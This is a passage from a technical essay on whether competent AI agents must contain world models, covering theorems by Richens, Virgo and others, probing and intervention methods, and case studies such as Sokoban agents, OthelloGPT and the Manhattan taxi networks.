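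The 2025 theorem avoids this paradox because a transition function describes the results of each action without predicting which action the agent will choose. The theorem also treats the agent as separate from the environment, even though a household robot's computer is one of the objects in the house.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model the agent as a computation running inside an environment that can run any computation. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. They prove that such an agent in effect faces a partly hidden environment with infinitely many states, so the environment is larger than the agent, whatever the agent's size.

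Lewandowski and colleagues also conclude that an agent in their setting is suboptimal if it stops learning. That conclusion depends on their objective, *interactivity*, which rewards behaviour that keeps becoming more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past experience. An agent that has settled into a routine therefore scores badly by definition. Under a different objective, such as opening one particular door, an agent might have nothing left to learn.

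### A door that can break

Suppose each push on the closed door opens it with probability 0.3, leaves it closed with probability 0.6, and snaps the handle with probability 0.1. Once the handle snaps, the door stays shut whatever the robot does. The broken door is a *trap state*, a state the robot cannot leave, so the environment is no longer communicating.

The proof fails because it relies on an imaginary action that instantly returns the agent to the closed door. Once the handle is broken, that action would have to repair it, and the agent has no real way to do that.

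Suppose the robot starts at the open door, where neither of its two signals can break anything, and must bet on how often the handle will snap in 50 attempts. A snap makes further attempts impossible, so the robot can complete all 50 only if the handle never snaps or snaps on the last one. The chance of no snap is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the chance of a snap only on the last attempt is 0.9⁴⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.06%. A perfect robot therefore bets on no snaps, which makes the estimated chance of a snap 0. The theorem's bound would allow an error of about 0.042, but the actual error is 0.1.

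More attempts don't help, because the odds stay at 9 to 1 in favour of no snaps. The estimated chance of a snap would be 0 even if the handle snapped on 40% of pushes. The other estimates from the perfect robot's bets are also wrong. As the number of attempts grows, they approach 1/3 for opening and 2/3 for staying closed, which are the correct proportions only among pushes that don't break the handle.

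Lotteries with known odds can still reveal the risk. A perfect robot would rather bet that the next push will snap the handle than take a ticket with a 5% chance of winning, but it prefers a 15% ticket to the bet. With more finely spaced tickets, even a robot with a δ of 0.1 must switch from the bet to the ticket between about 9% and 11%. The comparison needs only one push, so it works even though the robot can't repeat the push.

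As with the jamming latch, bets on openings can replace the tickets. A perfect robot would rather bet on a snap, which has a 0.1 chance, than on two openings in a row, which have a 0.09 chance. A proof using such bets might therefore cover some irreversible risks.

We can't recover facts about states that the agent can't reach, whatever questions we ask. If the handle has already snapped when the robot arrives, the best achievable chance of success is 0 on every goal that requires pushing an unbroken door. Every policy then meets the standard on those goals, even that of a robot that knows nothing about doors.

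Nayebi also assumes a communicating environment, and argues that this assumption excludes permanently isolated regions rather than realistic control problems. But many realistic problems include irreversible mistakes. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a self-driving car can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

### Who could know the risk?

The lottery can show that a robot knows the risk of the door handle snapping, but not how the robot could have learned it. The robot has only one door, so it can't measure the risk by pushing until the handle breaks.

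Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and an agent new to the environment cannot tell which is which. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, and then essentially try everything.

Their solution is a mentor, who shows the agent what to do when it asks for help. The agent must also be able to apply what it learns in one state to similar states. Under these and other standard assumptions, the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor approaches zero over time, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm either constantly asks the mentor for help or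 almost certainly causes a catastrophe. The agent can safely ask less and less often only if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. If describing how states differ requires d numbers, the bound on the average shortfall after T steps falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/(2d+2)). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many steps when d is 1, and about 4 million times as many when d is 10.

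A mentor can also make an agent safe without giving it a world model. For example, a robot might learn from its mentor never to push a door with a cracked handle. It would avoid such doors whether the handles snap on 1% of pushes or 50%, and it would do badly in a lottery that depended on knowing which rate was right. The 2025 theorem doesn't apply to this robot because it assumes an agent that does well at every goal, and doing as well as a mentor at one job is a much weaker standard.

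### Betting before the first push

The robot places its bet with its first action, so one that has never seen the door must bet on 50 pushes before making any.

Suppose a robot starts by treating every probability of opening from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then expects every number of openings from 0 to 50 to be equally likely, so it bets on "more than k" up to k = 24 and on "at most k" from k = 25 onwards. These bets give an estimate of 0.5 for every door. At the sticky door, the chance of more than 24 openings is about 0.2%, so the robot fails on that bet more than 99% of the time.

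Yet this robot may be an excellent learner. After 100 pushes, its estimate will typically be within about 5 percentage points of the truth. It could do well for years at almost any job involving the door, but it doesn't meet the theorem's standard because of what it doesn't know at the start.

The questioner could let the robot practise by pushing the door 100 times before it bets. The robot's bets would then reveal a probability of about 0.3, but the questioner could have made the same estimate by counting how often the door opened during practice. The robot's policy is a rule for turning experience into bets, and that rule is the same whether the door opens 30% or 90% of the time.

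Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal in nature might have to meet their standard if it must succeed without repeated attempts, "perhaps due to risk of death". But death is a trap state, so an environment that includes it isn't communicating. The theorem could still apply to a safe region in which the animal can move around freely, but its proof doesn't cover the dangers that make first-time success necessary.

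They also accept that agents can meet the standard only in what they call "solvable" domains, where it is feasible to learn the dynamics and plan with them over long periods. In other domains, they write, an agent will need some online learning (learning while acting), which will be limited by how fast the agent can interact with its environment. An agent that relies on such learning can be highly capable without satisfying the theorem's premise.

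### Doors that change

If rust gradually lowers the chance that a push opens the door, there is no single probability to recover. A designer can restore fixed probabilities by including the amount of rust in the state. But the agent can then never return to a state with less rust, so the environment is no longer communicating. Adding the date to the state causes the same problem, and if time has no end, it also gives the environment infinitely many states.

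An agent in a changing environment may do better with a recent estimate than with an accurate long-run average. Suppose a push opens a door 20% of the time in damp months and 60% of the time in dry ones, and a delivery robot can take a three-step detour instead. A robot that uses only the 40% average estimates that it will need 2.5 pushes, so it always pushes. It needs five pushes on average in damp months and 1.7 in dry ones, or about 3.3 overall, which is worse than always taking the detour. A robot that relies on its most recent pushes can take the detour in damp months and push in dry ones. It averages about 2.3 steps, plus the occasional pushes needed to check the door.

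### What a smaller agent can use

An agent that can't hold a full model can use a coarse one that leaves out most of the detail. Suppose a robot's chores depend on only 3 of the house's 30 features. Those 3 features have 8 combinations, so with 5 actions the model has 320 transitions instead of 6 × 10¹⁸. *Embedded Agency* lists high-level models and models that work at several levels among the open problems for agents that are part of their environments. One difficulty is knowing what to leave out. For the delivery robot, a model that omits the weather gives the misleading average of 40%.

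A second option is a local model, like the partial models that cover only relevant actions. The agent must then know where its model applies. In another experiment by Khetarpal and colleagues, a search program had a perfect model of what each action of a simulated robot arm would do. It still failed badly at stacking three blocks when it had wrong information about which actions were possible, especially when it had little time.

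The agent can also rely on a good learning rule. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou's *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) extends the mathematics of regret to agents that learn from a single stream of experience, and drops many of the usual restrictions on the environment. In a related informal discussion, *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* places language models, which can improve at a task after seeing a few examples, between systems with fixed responses and ideal agents that adapt to every detail of their situation.

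For the sticky door, the learning rule can simply count pushes and openings. A robot with this rule could face a thousand unfamiliar doors and, after pushing each one a few dozen times, have a fair estimate of how often it opens, as long as the handles don't break.

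## Is information in an agent's behaviour the same as a model inside it?

A robot that counts pushes and openings stores its estimate in two counters, where an engineer could read it. The 2025 theorem guarantees less, namely that someone who questioned a competent robot for long enough could work the estimate out. Researchers use at least five standards for saying that an agent contains a model:

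1. Some function maps the environment's states to the agent's responses. This is the standard from 1970.
2. A fixed algorithm can compute the transition function, within a stated error, from the agent's choices alone.
3. An observer can describe the agent as having beliefs about the environment and updating them on evidence.
4. A decoder from a class of simple functions, fixed in advance, can turn the agent's internal activity into a description of the environment.
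5. Such a decoder exists, and changing the decoded part of the activity changes the agent's actions as the description predicts.

Three machines show how much the standards differ. The first is a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever its sensor reads below 21 degrees. The second is a robot at the sticky door. It uses a giant lookup table that lists the best action for every goal up to a depth of 101, in every situation that could arise on the way. The third is a planner at the same door. It stores the door's eight transition probabilities, simulates possible plans and picks the one most likely to succeed.

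| Standard | Thermostat | Lookup table | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map from states to responses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recoverable from choices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Describable as having beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decodable from activity | Temperature only | Door's position; the 0.3 only from the stored rows | Door's position and the 0.3 |
| Decodable and used | Temperature only | Door's position only | Door's position and the 0.3 |

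The thermostat fails the second standard because nobody can ask it to bet, and it would switch at the same temperatures even if the heater were twice as strong. The lookup table and the planner take the same action in every situation, so they have the same policy, and no test of their choices can tell them apart.

Passing the fifth standard doesn't guarantee passing the second. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent may have learned a good model and still fail their standard of competence because it plans badly. If the planner's search stopped after ten steps, the agent would still store and use the 0.3, but its bets on 50 attempts might reveal nothing.

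### The beliefs of a thermostat

Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can describe every good regulator as having beliefs. They consider pairs that consist of the agent's internal state, x, and the environment's state, y. The observer first decides which pairs are good. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set of good pairs is closed, meaning that once the agent and environment are in it, they never leave. This is the *regulating set*, and it defines a *belief map*:

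ψ(x) = every y for which the pair (x, y) is in the regulating set

When the agent is in state x, the observer says it believes that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x).

Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the thermostat's heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The goal is to keep the room between 19 and 25 degrees. If the room starts at 20 degrees with the heater on, it will alternate between 20 with the heater on and 21 with it off. These two pairs of temperature and heater state form a regulating set. Under the belief map, the thermostat is certain that the room is at 20 degrees whenever the heater is on, and at 21 whenever it is off.

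The beliefs also have to change as a careful reasoner's would. The reasoner starts with every state it considers possible, works out where its action would lead from each, and discards the results that conflict with the new sensor reading. The agent's new belief must include every state that remains, but it can include others because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget.

By definition, the set is closed when every pair in it leads to another pair in it, and this is exactly the condition for the beliefs to update properly. Since the set contains only good pairs, the agent also always believes that its goal is satisfied.

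The description isn't unique, because the thermostat also has a larger regulating set, in which the heater can be on at any temperature from 19 to 24 and off at any from 20 to 25. Under this set, we would attribute to the same device, with the same wiring, only the belief that the room is between 19 and 24 degrees when the heater is on. Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer chooses the description, and also decides what counts as part of the agent and what the agent is trying to do.

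The beliefs don't have to be about the agent's real surroundings either. The theorem applies to any environment in which the agent would succeed, including one the observer has imagined. An observer can therefore describe a thermostat in a box in a warehouse as having beliefs about a living room.

Every successful regulator meets this standard, so meeting it reveals little. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a doorstop, which has one internal state and therefore one belief that never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs narrow as clues come in. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that designers should start by building a model. They suggest that an interesting model requires the agent and its environment to be closely intertwined, but they don't yet have a way to measure this.

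The theorem also assumes an environment without randomness. Virgo and colleagues expect it to extend easily to environments described by what can and can't happen. At the sticky door, the agent's beliefs would then include that a push might open the door, but not the probability 0.3.

### Beliefs inferred from choices

Representation theorems also let us attribute beliefs to an agent without looking inside it, but Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank all the available actions. Richens and colleagues object that a policy gives only the agent's favourite action in each situation, and that most current AI systems violate the axioms.

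An observer who knows only which actions an agent prefers can infer almost nothing about its beliefs. Suppose a robot pushes or pulls a door at random. Perhaps it doesn't care whether the door is open, in which case any belief about the door fits its behaviour. Or perhaps it wants the door open but thinks pushing and pulling work equally well.

Richens and colleagues' main theorem measures success in the real environment instead. Their variant for recovering the agent's own model, M, needs only choices that are roughly consistent with that model:

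chance of success according to M ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable chance according to M

Here δ allows for an agent that plans imperfectly with its model. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't show that it has one. The recovered model may also only describe the agent's behaviour, without being something inside the agent. If someone filled the robot's lookup table with the best actions for a door that opens half the time, the algorithm would return 0.5, even though the robot has no simulator.

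### How much work does the decoder do?

The fourth standard is the natural one for neural networks, whose internal activity is a long list of unlabelled numbers. Li and colleagues define it using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera photographs the living room, and a network turns the picture into internal activity and then into motor commands. The network contains a world model if decoding the activity gives the same result as describing the room directly, for example by marking the robot's position on a floor plan:

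decoder(activity(picture(room))) = description(room)

Both the decoder and the description must be simple. The decoder is usually a *linear* function, which multiplies each number in the activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

Without this limit, the decoder could do all the processing needed to find the robot. Even if the activity were just a copy of the camera picture, a powerful decoder could find the robot in it, as a person could. John Hewitt and Percy Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that if the activity preserves all the information in the input, a flexible enough decoder with enough training data can learn any task from it.

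One way to check a decoder is to train another of the same kind on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks, defines a decoder's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a decoder finds the robot's position 97% of the time but also reproduces random labels 95% of the time, its selectivity is only two percentage points, and its success may be mostly memorisation. A decoder's failure isn't conclusive either, because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, it shows only that a linear decoder can't find the property in the part of the network tested.

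Li and colleagues add two conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could get the same description from the raw input. The thermostat fails this condition because the temperature is its input. The condition is stricter than it looks, because raw data often contain information that isn't obvious. Five successive readings of a pendulum's position, for example, are generally enough to determine both its position and its speed. A model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function could get the description from the output. This excludes a network trained to report the robot's position, because it would have to represent that position anyway.

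Their definition covers the state of the world but not the effects of actions, which they leave to future work. Extending it to a transition function raises a problem. The robot's position varies, so a decoder has to get it from the activity. But at one door, the chance that a push works is always 0.3, so a decoder that ignored the robot and always answered "0.3" would always be right. A fair test would apply one decoder to robots from many doors.

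The planner passes that test, because the decoder only has to read one stored number. The lookup table can pass too, if the decoder may read its stored rows. Of the 51 rows about how often a push opens the door, 15 contain the bet "more than k", and 15/50 is 0.3. Counting rows is a linear operation, so restricting the decoder to linear functions doesn't exclude the table. The decoder would fail if it could read only the table's activity during one decision, because each decision uses a single row.

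Richens and colleagues' algorithm has the same advantage as this fair test, because it works unchanged for every competent agent and isn't trained on examples of the right answer. They argue that with a trained decoder, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the decoder or both. Unlike a decoder, though, their algorithm needs a guarantee that the agent is competent.

### Do intervention tests assume their answer?

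An agent may also contain decodable information that it never uses. Li and colleagues imagine a network whose activity has two parts. One part contains a world model, but the output depends only on the other, so erasing the model would not change any of the network's actions.

The fifth standard excludes this network by requiring an intervention. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews and had one neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. Researchers could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing that neuron at different values.

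The same test separates the planner from the lookup table. If an engineer changes the planner's 0.3 to 0.6, the planner will switch bets at 30 openings in 50 attempts instead of 15, and all its other plans that involve pushing the door will use the new number. No single entry in the table has this effect. The engineer would have to rewrite the rows for thresholds 15 to 29 and every other row whose best action depends on how often a push works.

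Richens and colleagues' warning about circular reasoning applies to anyone who assumes that the agent will respond to a changed representation as it should respond to a changed world, because that assumption already presupposes a causal model. An engineer who changes the representation and observes the agent's response does not make this assumption, because the test can fail, as it does for the table. The risk of circularity is greater when researchers search for a way of reading the network that makes the test succeed.

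To test whether a network uses a particular algorithm, researchers train a translation between the algorithm's variables and the network's activity. They then copy one translated variable from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, a perfect one exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The main assumptions are that the network's layers lose no information about the input, can produce every output, and have enough room for the algorithm's steps.

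The proof shows that the translation exists but not that anyone could find it, so the researchers also ran experiments. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name the recipient, Juana. The researchers matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models with random weights. With a complicated translation, the match was 100% accurate, even on examples that weren't used to fit the translation. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model.

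Philosophers have long worried that any physical system carries out any computation if the translation between them is loose enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the two debates. The theorem shows that requiring the right causes and effects does not remove the worry if the translation is unrestricted, though people had presumed it would.

Linear translations are safer, but they can fail too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. It records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, and nothing else in the network reads it. A direction in the network's activity controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear translation can combine the two into one variable. Copying this variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes the verb,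 so the network appears to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", even though the translation created that connection. The researchers found spurious features of this kind in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and conclude that passing an intervention test is necessary but not sufficient.

An intervention test is therefore most convincing when researchers choose the part to change on independent grounds, and when the same method fails on an untrained network. The planner's 0.3 meets the first condition, because the engineer knows where it is stored. In a trained network, researchers have to find the part first, and the search can produce a false result.

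### Can a size limit turn a table into a model?

The lookup table behaves correctly but lacks the internal structure people expect. Li and colleagues decline to say that a table of move sequences has a model of tic-tac-toe, even if it predicts every board perfectly. One reply is that such tables are impossibly large. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that a table is practical only in fairly simple environments, so an agent that chooses well in a rich one must contain a world model and use it as it acts.

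Altair develops the idea in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which considers whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one, with a world model, a planning component and a representation of its values. A lookup table could reproduce any successful agent's behaviour, so behaviour alone can't establish that a system has this structure. Altair proposes also limiting the length of the agent's program. If an agent receives one of two signals at each step, a table for 50 steps needs 2⁵⁰ rows, or about a thousand trillion, while a program that works out its actions can stay the same length however many steps there are.

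Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates that a table of 500 different inputs and 500 different outputs needs at least 1,000 × log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10,000, even with the best possible compression. A 5,000-bit program that gives the right output for all 500 inputs therefore can't be such a table. But it might be computing a different function from the intended one that happens to agree on those inputs. Commenters added that many real programs combine calculation with tables, so the line between the two isn't sharp.

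The sticky door shows how compression can produce a model. A plain list of answers to the 408 test bets takes 408 bits. But the answers for each transition switch only once, so the robot can store just the eight switching points, which takes 48 bits. Dividing each switching point by 50 gives the estimated probability of that transition, so the compressed table is already a list of estimated transition probabilities. If the robot also has to bet on 51 attempts, 52 attempts and so on, it becomes shorter to store the probabilities and a rule for calculating the bets.

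The 2025 theorem also implies a minimum size for a competent agent's program. One fixed algorithm can recover the model from any competent agent, so the program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the recovered model.

Compression leads to a model here because every bet depends on a transition probability. For other tasks, the shortest program may be a simple rule. In Altair's example, an agent gets out of a maze without loops by always keeping to the left wall. That rule is neither a table nor a model of the maze, so showing that a table would be too large doesn't show that the agent has a world model.

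Altair describes the problem as "still not a conjecture", because nobody has defined agent structure precisely, and would find a disproof just as exciting as a proof. Winter Cross's *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* gives a first result. It considers agents with a finite number of internal states in a series of ever larger environments. An agent that looks up its actions in a finite table eventually runs out of rows and falls back on one default action, so in the long run its performance grows no faster than that of an agent that always takes that action. If an agent's performance grows faster than that of every agent that always takes the same action, it can't be such a table. Cross proves that the diagram of its internal states must contain at least two separate loops, which lead to different actions.

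This is an inference from behaviour to structure, but a weak one, as Cross acknowledges. Even the thermostat has two such loops, since it keeps the heater on while the reading is low and off while the reading is high.

### What behaviour alone can't show

Richens and colleagues don't claim that their proof shows how an agent uses its model, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* likewise makes no claim about the form a model must take inside the agent.

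A better proof from the same assumptions couldn't remove this limit. The lookup table and the planner have the same policy, so anything that follows from the policy alone must be true of both. Showing that an agent uses its model requires either examining the agent's insides or assuming something more about them, such as a maximum size.

Nayebi makes a stronger claim, that an agent must have certain internal structure to perform well. The theorem about memory does apply to the agent's internal state, but only because it assumes that the past can affect the agent's choices solely through its memory. It also doesn't specify how the memory represents the difference between two histories, so a recording of everything the agent has seen would satisfy it.

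Information in the policy is enough for some purposes. An engineer who wants to check the robot's plans could extract the 0.3 from the lookup table and put it in a separate simulator. But if someone oils the latch and a push now works 60% of the time, changing one number corrects all the planner's decisions about pushing, while the table's rows still hold the answers for the old door until someone rewrites them.

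## Do successful model-free agents escape the conclusion?

The giant lookup table for the sticky door is hypothetical, but engineers have trained many successful agents without giving them a model. Any of these agents might be competent without containing a model, which would refute the necessity claim. To find out, we have to check whether each agent meets a theorem's premises and whether anyone has found a model inside it.

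### Robots with one job

Brooks built robots out of layers of simple reactions, such as turning away from obstacles. Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist, described even simpler vehicles. One has two light sensors, each wired to the wheel on the opposite side. Light from the left speeds up the right wheel, which turns the vehicle left, towards the light. Virgo and colleagues cite Braitenberg's vehicles as one of many artificial life systems that work with no apparent model. They also cite Randall Beer's simulated agents, one of which catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds.

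These agents seem to contradict the title of Conant and Ashby's paper, but they don't contradict the 2025 theorem. The light-seeking vehicle has one goal, and nobody can ask it to bet on how often it will reach the lamp. Its wiring reflects only the fact that speeding up the wheel opposite the brighter side brings the lamp closer.

### A Sokoban player that plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a type of model-free agent that outperforms MuZero at this game.

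Each layer of the agent's network holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict, from the numbers for one square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. These decoders did far better than decoders given only the board. The predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the predictions became more accurate if the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

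To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the decoder's pattern for "never" to the agent's activations at the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent then walked the long way in 90–99% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 56–81%. With random patterns of similar size, the figures were 28–34% and 4–32%.

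A plan records what the agent will do, not what would happen if it did something else, so it isn't a model. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found part of the missing model in the connections that build the plan. If a route takes a box right from one square, these connections extend the route to the next square on the right. Walls produce negative signals, which stop the route and travel back along it until another route can take over. So the connections encode where a push moves a box and when it can't move one, which Taufeeque and colleagues call "some components of a transition model".

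The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 that hold routes lowered the agent's solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level when Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the route-building connections by 40%. A table of memorised boards would have had no entry for that level. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately.

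No theorem implies that this agent must contain a model, since it has one goal and can make permanent mistakes. The network's design probably helped it learn one. The network has a place for every square and applies the same connections everywhere, so a rule such as "a pushed box moves one square" is easy to learn. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

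### Chess without search

Most chess programs try out sequences of moves before choosing one. Leela Chess Zero's network can pick strong moves without this search. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) recounts, Erik Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that the network still looks ahead. Interfering with its activity at a single square had an unusually large effect on its choice of move if a piece would land on that square later in the best line.

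Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. How it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles for which the network seems to find the right move partway through its calculation and then choose another, and attributes these failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

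Leela's network didn't learn in a purely model-free way, because its training games came from a program that searched using the rules of chess. Like the Sokoban player, the network contains part of a model, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because the network has only one goal and captured pieces never return to the board.

### One model of Othello or many rules?

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network OthelloGPT learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without being told the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reviews the early evidence that it contains a world model. OthelloGPT's predictions are legal more than 99% of the time, a linear decoder can read the board from its activity, and changing the board encoded in that activity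 changes the moves it predicts. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues doubt that networks like these rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network on a few labelled games. A network that relies on the board should give two games the same label if they lead to the same position. On this test, a network of OthelloGPT's type scored 0.70 after learning Othello, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained network was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. Networks trained to draw the board often drew wrong discs in positions that still allowed exactly the right set of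 next moves.

The training task may explain this. Making a legal next move is a goal settled at the next step, and such goals can require very little. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four in which seven columns each hold 1,000 discs and play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions. Its chance of completing all 7,000 moves legally is about 1 in 94 billion.

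A set of local rules can also be a coherent model of Othello, because the rules of the game are local. Whether a move is legal depends on the lines of discs running out from one square. A complete set of correct local rules, applied to a correct board, would amount to a transition function. Some researchers say that OthelloGPT contains "bags of heuristics", meaning many local rules, and not a coherent model. But finding such rules counts against a model only if they are wrong or don't work from the same board. Li and colleagues treat OthelloGPT as a mixture of a world model and brittle heuristics, which fits the evidence better than either extreme.

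### Good directions from a bad map

The taxi experiment by Vafa and colleagues (2024) looks more like a counterexample. They trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections, to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. One network was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, and 97% of its routes for new pairs of origin and destination were the shortest possible.

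The researchers then tried to reconstruct a street map from the networks' routes. Their map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to routes from the true map at the same rate as in the networks' routes. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

They also forced the networks to take random legal turns. The table shows how often the rest of the ride was still valid:

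| Chance of a forced turn at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Network trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns. At the 1% setting, a ride of that length has roughly a one-in-three chance of including a forced turn, and about one ride in three failed. So a single forced turn seems to have been enough to make many rides fail.

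This is what we would expect from the theorems. Driving in this simplified Manhattan involves no chance, so every transition probability is 0 or 1, and the 2025 theorem allows no error in such probabilities. If an agent's choices imply even one wrong street, the agent must fail completely at some goal.

Detours are a natural place to find that failure. The goal of an ordinary ride, to eventually reach the destination, has a depth of one, and the theorem guarantees nothing about agents that are good only at such goals. "Turn west now, then eventually reach the destination" has a depth of two. To achieve it, the network has to determine which intersection the turn leads to. If someone entered that intersection as a new origin, the network would usually give good directions again. It seems to lack the link between the turn and the intersection, which a transition function supplies.

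Nayebi's theorem about memory supports the same conclusion. The network receives a list of turns but not its position, so it has to keep track of where it is. If it fails to distinguish two intersections, it will give the same directions from both, even though some directions that are legal from one will be illegal from the other.

But failing on detours doesn't prove that a network has no map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map inside it. They could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test the map's streets, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct intersection's pattern grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

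The network uses this map, but it sometimes loses track of the current intersection. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activity, so their patterns overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens and another intersection's pattern can take over. Such situations made up 0.1% of training but 5.4% of one test. Removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure.

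Beckmann and colleagues also reinterpret one of the 2024 tests, which checked whether a network allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection. The random-walks network passed only half the time. But in all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, its activity showed the correct intersection after both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. A network can therefore contain an accurate map and still give directions that are inconsistent with it.

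This defence applies to the network that handled detours fairly well. The one that failed had learned only from shortest routes, so its training data rarely showed what happens after a pointless turn. The 2024 paper found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on randomly generated games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Experts visit few of the positions they could reach, so a network that learns only from experts can do well with a model of only a small part of the environment.

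### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits learns the law of gravity. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Across five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when they applied it to a program that was given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

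This isn't a counterexample to the theorems either, because the network takes no actions and pursues no goals. It also predicts the next position well enough that it already contains much of a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. Vafa and colleagues also ask for a compact law that can answer new questions. The network may be in a similar position to Kepler, who could predict orbits from ellipses without knowing about forces.

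The failure also depended on the network's design. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with initially unrelated codes, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. The researchers replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. The new network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it computed forces, as Newton did. Their test was simpler than the original, because each planet moved around a fixed sun whose gravitational strength never varied.

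### Robots and language-model agents

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Unlike the Sokoban player, it can pursue many goals. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for a world model in one such system. They described each change in the robot's surroundings as the difference between two successive encoded states, and trained decoders to predict it from the system's internal activity. These decoders predicted the change better than decoders given only the encoded states. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains a world model, and found hints that it develops during training. But decoders can't show whether OpenVLA uses this information to choose the robot's movements.

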